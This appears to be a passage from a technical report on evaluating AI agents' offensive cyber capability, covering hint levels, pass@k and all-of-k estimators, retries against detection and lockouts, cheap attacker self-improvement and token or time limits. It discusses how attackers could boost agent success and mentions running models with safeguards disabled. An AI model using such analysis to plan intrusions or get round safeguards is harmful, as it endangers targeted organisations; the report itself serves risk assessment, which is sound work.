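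GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per attempt on the ranges, where the limit was 120. At most 3 of its 24 attempts can therefore have ended within the first hour, and the time limit probably ended many of the others. An agent that fails at the time limit might have succeeded with more time. GLM also used fewer tokens than any other agent, which suggests that it was slow rather than doing more work. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time because a slow provider can make a model look less capable. They cite *ExploitGym* (He, Holz and Song, 2026), in which the number of turns that different models took within the same two hours varied about eightfold.

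**Refusals.** Opus stopped 12 of its range runs on safety grounds, and Liu and colleagues excluded these runs from its success rates. The same count of 12 appears under both the results without hints (24 Opus runs) and the results for all three levels (72 runs), so the refusals could make up half of the runs without hints or a sixth of all runs. If they made up half of the runs without hints, counting them as failures would cut the 15.0% to about 7 or 8%. Excluding them makes sense in a test of capability, but Opus's rate may then cover an easier or harder mix of ranges than the other agents' rates. He and colleagues reduced this problem in their main experiments by using trusted-access programmes, which let researchers run the models with safeguards disabled.

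These differences weaken the ranking of the agents much more than the comparison between hint levels, because each agent kept its scaffold and limits throughout. Opus is a partial exception because it used half as many tokens with the network layout as at the other two levels. Its drop from 15.0% to 10.6% may therefore have had little to do with the layout.

### Why a location helped and a network map did not

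The location hint doubled GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate on the web and raised every other agent's too. The any-of-three rate, which counts a success in any of three attempts, rose by an average of 12.1 percentage points across the six agents. Liu and colleagues say the largest gain from this hint was 21.8 points, but the largest in their results is 19.1, for GPT-5.5's any-of-three rate.

Agents without the hint often stayed on the front pages of an application and never reached the page with the flaw. Liu and colleagues measured how many interactions separate each flaw from the front page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away and 11% of those six away. A list of vulnerable addresses makes most of this exploration unnecessary, but the agent still has to work out which input is vulnerable and how to exploit it.

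Adding the type of each flaw raised the average any-of-three rate by only another 3.3 points. The agents already had a list of categories in the prompt, and an address often suggests the type. DeepSeek's single-attempt rate rose from 14.5% to 20.6% with the type, while Qwen's and Kimi's fell slightly. Without hints, DeepSeek's any-of-three rate was 10 points below GPT-5.5's, but with both hints the two agents tied at 43.6%. A test that supplied both hints and reported only the any-of-three rate would have shown them as equal.

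Giving the agents the network layout didn't change their average any-of-three rate on the ranges. Qwen's rate rose, DeepSeek's and Kimi's fell, and the other three agents' rates stayed the same. An agent can learn much of the layout by scanning, so the hint saves it some routine work. The layout doesn't show which machines are decoys, and the agent must still take over a connecting machine before it can reach the inner machines.

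The failed runs are consistent with this. Agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one range, they broke into a company wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the login details that led to the next system. A map helps with neither problem, but the fullest hints address both because they identify the weak machines and their flaws and sometimes include the location of login details. These hints raised the average any-of-three rate by 13.4 points. Because they combine several kinds of information, the experiment can't show which kind mattered most.

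Part of that gain may come from errors building up along a path. In a hypothetical network of four machines that must be entered in order, an agent with a 60% chance of entering each machine it reaches would capture about 33% of them on average. If hints raised that chance to 72%, the average would rise to about 47%. The 12-point gain per machine adds 14 points to the final score because the agent also reaches the later machines more often.

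### Separating finding from exploiting

To solve a web task, the agent has to find the flaw and then exploit it:

success rate = chance of finding the flaw × chance of exploiting it once found

When testers tell an agent where the flaw is, its chance of finding the flaw is close to 100%, so its success rate estimates its chance of exploiting a flaw it has found. GPT-5.5's success rate was 32.1% with the location and 16.1% without hints. Dividing 16.1% by 32.1% gives 50%, which suggests that GPT-5.5 found about half of the flaws unaided and exploited about a third of those it found. The same calculation suggests that Kimi found 25% of the flaws and Opus found 71%.

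The 50% is probably too high, because it assumes that the flaws an agent finds unaided are no easier to exploit than the rest. An invented set of 100 flaws shows the problem:

| Flaws | Number | Found unaided | Exploited once found | Solved without location | Solved with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 60% | 65% | 15.6 | 26 |
| Hard | 60 | 10% | 10% | 0.6 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 30% | 32% if all were found | 16.2 | 32 |

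The totals almost match GPT-5.5's results. The agent found 30% of the flaws, but dividing 16.2 by 32 gives an estimate of 51%. In general, if the agent finds flaw *i* with probability *fᵢ* and then exploits it with probability *eᵢ*, the division gives Σ*fᵢeᵢ* / Σ*eᵢ*. This is an average of the probabilities of finding each flaw, with more weight on flaws that are easier to exploit. It is too high whenever those flaws are also easier to find.

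The flaws in AgentCyberRange varied in difficulty. Over three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 solved 31 different flaws, 17 of them at least twice. These counts and its average rate imply that it solved 5 flaws in all three attempts and 79 in none. If every flaw had been equally difficult, we would expect fewer than one to be solved every time and about 65 never to be solved. This doesn't prove that the hidden flaws were also harder to exploit, but difficulty varied enough that the bias could be large.

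Other features of the test push the estimate down. An agent has 150 steps for about seven flaws, or roughly 20 per flaw, and one that knows the locations can spend nearly all of them on exploitation. The 32.1% may therefore overstate how well GPT-5.5 exploits flaws when it also has to search, and dividing by too large a figure makes the share found look too small. Agents without hints also spent effort on real flaws that earned no credit, such as a previously unknown one that GPT-5.5 discovered in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation tool, which wasn't on the benchmark's list.

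The test software records each agent's actions, so researchers could measure the share found more directly by counting how often an agent visited the vulnerable address and recognised that something was wrong there.

Even if GPT-5.5 had found every flaw, its success rate would only have doubled. When it was told a flaw's location and type, two-thirds of its attempts to exploit the flaw still failed. For this agent, exploiting flaws within the step limit looks like at least as large an obstacle as finding them, although Liu and colleagues name insufficient exploration as the main cause of failure on the web track.

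### Hints compared with extra attempts

GPT-5.5 got most of the benefit of full hints from extra attempts without them. On the web track, full hints raised its single-attempt rate by 17.0 points, from 16.1% to 33.0%. With three attempts and no hints, it solved 28.2% of the flaws at least once, a gain of 12.1 points, about 70% of the gain from full hints. On the ranges, full hints added the equivalent of six machines out of 41, and the extra attempts added five, about 80% as much. Averaged over all six agents, three attempts without hints achieved more than 90% of the gain from full hints on both tracks.

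Extra attempts help because the agents vary a lot from run to run. In one attempt at a range, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made exploitation tool and failed. In another attempt at the same range, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. A hint might have led it to the right method sooner, but it found that method without one.

However, three attempts used about three times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 45 million tokens per web application over three attempts without hints, against 14 million for one attempt with full hints. On the ranges, it used 112 million and 34 million. Hints therefore improved results far more per token than extra attempts did. Liu and colleagues didn't test one attempt with three times the budget, so a single longer attempt might have produced part of the gain from trying again.

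The comparison still matters for judging risk, because an attacker who knows nothing about a target can't buy accurate hints but can pay for more attempts. The single-attempt success rate without hints therefore underestimates how often such an attacker would succeed, at least on targets like these.

The any-of-three rate needs more caution on the ranges than on the web. An attacker can collect web flaws from three attempts and use them all. On the ranges, the testers reset the network each time, and the 43.9% counts every machine that GPT-5.5 took over in at least one attempt, which may be more than it took over in any single attempt.

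Hints and extra attempts together more than doubled GPT-5.5's measured success. With full hints, it took control of 68.3% of the scored machines at least once in three attempts, compared with a single-attempt rate of 31.7% without hints. The scaffold and the limits on each attempt were the same in both cases.

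## How extra attempts change the success rate

An agent that solves a task in 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred attempts. A test report could truthfully give any of these numbers. The one that matters for risk depends on how many attempts an attacker could really make.

### Four ways to count successes

Testers can report the chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1), that at least one of k attempts succeeds (the any-of-k rate, or pass@k), and that all k attempts succeed (the all-of-k rate). As k grows, the any-of-k rate never falls and the all-of-k rate never rises. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced the all-of-k rate as pass^k because such jobs require consistency.

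An agent's average success rate can differ widely from the share of tasks it solves at least once or every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts, but it solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% of them all 20 times. These were not hacking tasks, but if hacking results varied as much, an attacker who can discard failed attempts would care about the 89.4%, and a company relying on the agent would care about the 10.9%.

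Some tests also allow several submissions within one attempt. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave agents three separate attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks and accepted up to three answers per attempt. They averaged the results across attempts, so GPT-5.5's score of 94.1% is a single-attempt rate, although the agent could submit up to nine answers per task in total. Within an attempt, the agent keeps its earlier work between submissions, including any wrong idea it is following, so the formulas below, which assume independent attempts, don't apply to submissions.

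Extra submissions help more on some tasks than on others. An agent is very unlikely to guess a long secret flag, so on tasks that require one, extra submissions mainly help an agent that formatted the flag badly or found a decoy. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let agents submit flags until they ran out of turns, and wrong flags accounted for only about one in 40 failures on Cybench. In CyberGym, agents get crash feedback on each submission, so allowing only one would make the test much harder.

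### Estimating the any-of-k rate

Testers could estimate pass@3 by running groups of three attempts and counting the groups with a success, but this wastes data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the estimator that most researchers now use. For c successes in n attempts, with k no larger than n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, C(7, 3) = 35 of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%.

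A more obvious method is to calculate 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% from the observed rate of 30%, but this underestimates pass@3 on average. The observed rate is an estimate from ten attempts, and underestimating the true rate lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. If the true rate is exactly 30%, the true pass@3 is 65.7%. Testers who ran many sets of ten attempts would then get an average of 61.4% with the obvious method and 65.7% with the standard estimator.

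The standard estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true single-attempt success rate is about 7% to 65%. For pass@3, the interval is about 19% to 96%.

The matching estimator for the all-of-k rate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which gives 1/120, or 0.8%, in the same example. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out both estimators and adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Testers can meet this condition by resetting the target, but attackers usually can't reset a company's network.

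### What a row of failures rules out

If all ten attempts fail, the estimator gives zero for every k up to 10, but the true success rate may still be well above zero. An agent with a single-attempt success rate of p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest single-attempt rate not ruled out | Chance of this record if the true rate is 5% |
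|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | below 0.1% |

If an agent fails every attempt at a task, the highest success rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence would still give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of new attempts. Ten failures therefore can't rule out that an attacker with ten attempts would probably succeed. Testers would need about 2,840 failures in a row on a task to conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per CTF attempt, this could take 142 billion tokens.

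These limits on the success rate apply only to the conditions tested. Claude Fable 5 scored zero in 117 attempts on Cybench, but Kassianik and colleagues found that it had refused every time. More attempts under the same conditions would have given a tighter limit on how often it succeeds with its safeguards in place, but would not have measured its skill.

### Why an average rate is not enough

Extra attempts help only on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each task in a benchmark. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65%. On another benchmark, the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 10%.

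Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts and solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have solved 98.8%. On the ranges of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 43.9% with three attempts, but it would have risen to 68% if the ranges had been equally difficult. Applying 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to the average rate would have greatly overstated the benefit of retries in both cases.

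Putting a single task's estimated success rate into that formula gives a result that is slightly too low on average, while using the average success rate over tasks of different difficulty usually gives one that is much too high. Testers avoid both errors by calculating pass@k for each task with the standard estimator and then averaging the results.

The spread can also change which agent looks better. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three tasks. One agent has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, an average of 53%, and the other has 5%, 10% and 25%, an average of 13%. With more attempts, the first agent quickly solves two tasks and then gains almost nothing, while the second gradually solves all three. The paper gives roughly 20 attempts as the point where the second agent overtakes the first, but its probabilities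 give 11. After 100 attempts, the first agent has an any-of-k rate of 70% and the second nearly 100%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even if testers knew the exact success rate on every task in a benchmark, they would still be uncertain about tasks outside it. Extra attempts give more precise success rates for the benchmark's own tasks, but testers can only learn how far the result generalises by adding more tasks.

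### Predicting the effect of more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for measuring repeated attempts on a large scale. It gave models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

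Extra attempts did not help some models. The Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, which puts the success rate of a single attempt at any one problem below about 0.03%. This is strong evidence that the models lacked the capability, at least with this prompt and no tools. The models in these experiments are now old. Testers rarely run nearly as many hacking attempts, because a long hacking attempt costs far more than a short answer to a mathematics problem.

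In most of the experiments, the curves rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is surprising. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved tasks shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k raised to a negative power. (They fitted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the unsolved share when most tasks are solved.)

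Their explanation is that benchmarks contain a tail of very hard tasks. After 100 attempts, an agent has solved nearly all tasks whose single-attempt success rate is well above 1%, and most of the unsolved tasks have a rate below 1%. How fast the overall success rate then rises depends on how many such tasks there are. If single-attempt rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the unsolved share after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task instead had a 50% success rate, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

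Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in data on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. Jailbreaks succeeded against it on every prompt within the attempts allowed, so it had no tail of very hard prompts, and its curve rose faster than the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and using it to forecast results for larger k. On artificial data, this method predicted the shape of the curve from far fewer attempts than fitting the curve directly required.

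Such forecasts depend on an assumption about tasks that the agent has not yet solved. In an invented example, the agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in half of benchmark A and no chance of solving the rest. On benchmark B, it has a 10% chance of solving each task in four-fifths of the benchmark and a 60% chance of solving each of the rest.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in both of two attempts | 8% | 8% |
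| Tasks solved in one of two attempts | 24% | 24% |
| Tasks solved in neither | 68% | 68% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 72% |
| pass@100 | 50% | almost 100% |

Testers who made two attempts per task would expect identical results on A and B, however many tasks they added. They would need a third attempt per task to begin to tell A and B apart. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves more generally that n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the same results are normally compatible with a range of values.

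In an analysis of the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues published, using only 16 attempts per problem left the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on the mathematics set MATH fell to about 3%. A moderate number of extra attempts can therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty, though testers can't know in advance how many they need.

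Singh and Singh argue that evaluators can still forecast, but should separate what they measured from what they assumed. Their simplest safeguard is a range based only on the number of tasks with no success, and this range can be very wide. For example, if an agent left 50 of 100 tasks unsolved after ten attempts each, the 95% range for pass@100 is from 40% to over 99.9%.

### What an attacker could gain for $36

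The rates so far come from repeating the same attempt, but an attacker can also improve the agent between attempts. Wei and colleagues measured how much this helps on a budget of 8 hours on one H100 (a graphics processor used for AI), which they priced at less than $36. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and allowed no stronger model and no outside knowledge.

| Method | What the attacker does | Amount the budget allows |
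|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the same agent again from the start | Up to 33 attempts per task with 20 turns each |
| Longer attempts | Allows more turns of command and response | 5 attempts per task with 50 turns each |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model study its last failure and write advice for the next attempt | Up to 15 rounds |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | One training run, with up to 3 attempts per task afterwards |
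| Workflow refinement | Has the model rewrite how the scaffold plans and acts | About 2 GPU hours per revision |

The researchers tested repeated and longer attempts on three CTF benchmarks, InterCode CTF (from a high-school competition), NYU CTF and Cybench. They compared all five methods under the fixed budget only on 36 InterCode CTF tasks, where the unimproved agent had a single-attempt success rate of 58%. The budget raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to roughly 81% or higher, which is about eight more tasks.

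Prompt refinement worked best and also beat repeated attempts with an unchanged prompt, so an ordinary any-of-k rate can underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failures. The model wrote the refinement advice from its own failed attempt, so the advice is not a hint in the sense used earlier. Because these attempts are not independent, the standard estimator doesn't apply, and Wei and colleagues counted a task as solved if any round up to k had solved it.

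Self-training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k). After five passes through a training set of only 33 successful attempts, the model did better on the test tasks at every k. After ten passes, its pass@1 on the practice tasks was higher still, but its pass@k for larger k was lower. Its attempts had become more alike, so a retry was less likely to produce a new idea.

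The 40% gain compares a single-attempt baseline with results that may count success on any of several attempts, so part of it comes from the change of measure. That part still matters for an attacker who can retry, but an attacker limited to one attempt benefits only from improvements to the single-attempt rate. Wei and colleagues also picked the best setting of each method by its score on the test tasks, which favours lucky results, and their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only 36 tasks.

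The model in this study failed about 37 of the 40 Cybench tasks in a typical run. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, which used a different setup, the newer models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 94.1% and 86.4%. An agent that already solves 94% of a benchmark can't improve by 40%, so the size of the gain in this study doesn't apply to agents that strong. A test with one fixed prompt still probably misses some ability that a cheap improvement would reveal, especially on tasks the agent sometimes solves.

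Wei and colleagues also compiled the number of attempts used in earlier evaluations. Cybench used 3, the NYU CTF study 5, OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini 12, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of at least one success is 14% with 3 attempts and 79% with 30. Scores that count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds therefore aren't directly comparable across these reports.

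### When an attacker can use every attempt

An any-of-k rate describes an attacker's chances only if the attacker can make all k attempts and recognise which one succeeded, and the target stays the same between attempts.

In many attacks, a successful attempt is easy to recognize because the attacker has gained access or obtained the secret data. In other fields, recognizing success can be the main obstacle. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at MATH problems from 100 to 10,000, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they used automated methods to pick one answer per problem, the share of correct final answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A similar problem arises when an agent searching software for unknown flaws returns many reports, most of them false. An attacker who has to check each report by hand can make use of fewer attempts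 than the computing budget allows.

The cost of retrying depends on p, the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who retries until the first success needs 1/p attempts on average, so a 5% rate means 20 attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the cost per success must also include any human review. The cost per success is usually small for CTF tasks. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved task for GPT-5.5, but this appears to be about three times too high, because it divides the cost of all three attempts by the number of tasks solved in an average attempt. The reported totals cover all 117 attempts, since Claude Opus 4.8's total is $94.58 and 39 attempts at the $2.10 limit would cost at most $81.90. Dividing GPT-5.5's total of $42.47 by its 110 successful attempts gives $0.39 per success.

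Targets differ most in whether they stay the same between attempts. Wei and colleagues separate non-stateful targets, which the attacker can reset or copy, from stateful ones, which keep the effects of earlier actions. Downloaded programs and files of stolen password hashes are non-stateful. An attacker can work on these in private for as long as their budget lasts, so success in any of k attempts is the right measure. For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues set k to 1.

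Setting k to 1 for every live target is too strict. An attacker who knows which software a company runs can often install the same software, retry on that copy until an exploit works, and then use it once on the real target. The any-of-k rate then applies to developing the exploit, and success against the real target depends on how reliably the finished exploit works. This is plausible for a browser or an operating system, which anyone can install, but much less so for a company's internal network. An attacker who doesn't care which company they hack can also try once against each of many similar targets.

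### Detection, lockouts and irreversible failure

The strongest reason to doubt an any-of-k rate is that failed attacks can alert the defenders, which many cyber ranges don't simulate. The UK AI Security Institute said the ranges in its test of Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. It plans to simulate defended environments with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

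**Detection** can end an attack after any failed attempt. For example, an agent might have a 5% single-attempt success rate, with a fixed chance after each failure that the defenders notice and shut it out for good.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Success with up to 10 attempts | Success with up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 33% | 51% |
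| 20% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being detected, the attacker gets about four attempts on average, and paying for 100 attempts instead of 10 adds almost nothing. Even with this risk of detection, the attacker's overall chance of success is four times the single-attempt rate.

It is unclear how likely detection is in practice. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly set off decoy services and left warnings in the logs, which suggests that their failures would often be visible. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders, and one defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. GPT-5.5's attempts on Liu and colleagues' ranges lasted 85 minutes on average, so a defender that fast might end many attempts before they finished. But detection doesn't always lead to containment. Elsewhere in the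 paper on dynamic ranges, defenders lost an early advantage because they failed to replace passwords or locked themselves out.

**Lockouts** limit the number of attempts. If a site blocks the attacker after three attempts, an agent with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 14% chance of success, however large its budget. A block that expires after a day only slows the attacker down, since 100 attempts would take about a month. Lockouts usually count single actions, such as failed logins, and one attempt by an agent may contain hundreds of these. A realistic lockout could therefore stop the agent partway through its first attempt, which would lower the success rate per attempt as well as the number of retries.

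An agent has only one usable attempt if failure is irreversible. For example, an exploit that crashes its target may prompt the owner to investigate and repair the flaw. In that case, the single-attempt success rate is the right measure for that target.

Effects that persist between attempts can also help the attacker. Testers start each attempt from a clean environment, but an intruder who has taken over one machine may still control it after failing at the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much this matters in an attack with ordered stages, where the attacker makes one try at a time. With four stages and a 5% chance of success on each try, 100 tries give the attacker at most a 0.06% chance of completing the attack if every failure sends them back to the start, and a 74% chance if they keep each completed stage.

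What testers can conclude from failed tries therefore depends on whether an attacker keeps completed stages after a failure. Suppose testers start an agent at each of the four stages ten times, and all 40 tries fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if every failure erases all progress, testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that an attacker with 169 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. If the attacker keeps completed stages, testers can conclude this for only 10 tries. Both results assume that the agent would do no better at any stage of a real attack than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the 40 failures can't confirm.

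## How token, step and time limits change the success rate

Testers can give an agent more chances to succeed by repeating an attempt or by letting each attempt run longer. Every test limits the length of an attempt somehow, because a stuck agent could otherwise keep spending money forever. When the limit is low, the success rate partly reflects how fast the agent works.

### Failures that leave the question open

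An attempt can fail because the agent submits a wrong answer or gives up, or because the scaffold stops the agent at a limit while it is still working. The last kind of failure is called budget-censored, because nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded with a higher limit. The term comes from statistics, where a medical study that ends after five years, for example, shows only that the surviving patients lived longer than that.

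AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports GPT-5.5's results on six tasks that AISI estimates would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too, so the limit probably caused all its earlier failures on that task.

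### The cumulative success curve

If testers record how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it succeeded, they can plot the share of attempts solved by every token count t:

S(t) = attempts that succeeded using at most t tokens / all attempts

This is the cumulative success curve. It never falls as t grows, and one set of long attempts also gives the result for every shorter limit.

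In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts the same task ten times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Seven attempts succeed, after 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 20 and 40 million tokens. The agent gives up on one attempt after 1.5 million tokens, and is still working on the other two when it reaches the limit.

| Token limit | Solved | Gave up | Stopped by the limit | Success rate | Rate if every stopped attempt would have succeeded |
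|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 million | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 50 million | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 90% |

With the lowest limit, testers can tell only that between 10% and 90% of these ten attempts would have succeeded with unlimited tokens. The highest limit narrows this range to between 70% and 90%.

Using only the first part of a long attempt to estimate success at a shorter limit assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under that limit. This is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its budget, as in the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues. An agent that knows it is running out of tokens might hurry or submit a guess.

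### Tokens, steps, time and money

Testers can limit an attempt in four ways, and each puts a different sort of agent at a disadvantage.

| Limit | Agents at a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Those that reason at length or carry a long history |
| Steps | Those that work in many small actions |
| Time | Those that run on slow or busy servers |
| Money | Those with expensive models |

**Tokens.** McFadyen and colleagues count both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. A scaffold normally resends the history so far with each call, so an agent uses up its budget faster the longer it works, unless the scaffold shortens the history. If the history is 100,000 tokens long and every resend counts, 25 more commands use up 2.5 million tokens.

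In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per Cybench attempt and GPT-5.5 averaged 21. Their success rates were fairly close, but would probably have looked much further apart under a limit of 50 tool calls.

Under a time limit, the success rate depends on the speed of the provider's servers as well as on the model. The GLM-5.1 attempts that came close to Liu and colleagues' two-hour limit suggest this. McFadyen and colleagues gave each call to the model up to 90 minutes and reran any attempt in which a call took longer.

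According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a $10 spending limit would stop Opus after about 12 million tokens but let DeepSeek use all 100 million.

A money limit is useful for estimating what an attacker could afford, but prices change, so the same limit may allow far more work a year later. Giving models different limits can also distort their ranking. Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Pro only $0.75 per attempt, while most other models had $2.10. It scored 43.9%, half the rate of the smaller v4 Flash. It spent an average of $0.57 per attempt, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit.

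### The AISI and Irregular experiment

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both shortened the agents' history so that the agents could keep going.

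Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones kept gaining at budgets where the older ones gained little. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cyber tests usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, though they might have solved some of these at 10 million if given more attempts. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

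In AISI's results, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. AISI did not measure these rates on any model. The budget doubles 4.6 times between 2 and 50 million tokens, so the success rate rises by an average of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. The gains must eventually slow because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

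Long attempts were still fairly cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost less than $1 on average for easier tasks and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550, which is little for a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous.

Low limits were easier to justify before late 2025. AISI writes that extra budget rarely changed the results until then, because agents lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI can't say exactly how much of the change since then came from better models and how much from better scaffolds. But models with the same type of scaffold differed in how much they gained from extra budget, so at least part of the change came from the models.

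### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens outside security. They ran six models on five other benchmarks, using context compaction, the summarising method described earlier, to keep long attempts going. They also included AISI's existing results on CTF tasks and The Last Ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Highest usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
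|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

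The last column, calculated from the others, corrects for how much each limit was raised. Terminal-Bench scores seem to change little in the paper's comparison mainly because the tested limit was only 1.4 times the usual one. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores changed very little even after this correction.

On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its success rate rose by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between 25 and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts (five at each of 71 tasks), so two more successes in that range were enough to meet the threshold. Some models may therefore have had little left to gain from a larger budget.

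The evidence that newer models gain more from higher limits is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's CTF curve rose once it had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation between this slope and the release date was 0.94, where 1 would mean every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. A test with a low limit would therefore understate the newest models' abilities most. Irregular's results independently confirm AISI's earlier finding, but these CTF results don't, because they also come from AISI's testing.

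### Reach, efficiency and reliability

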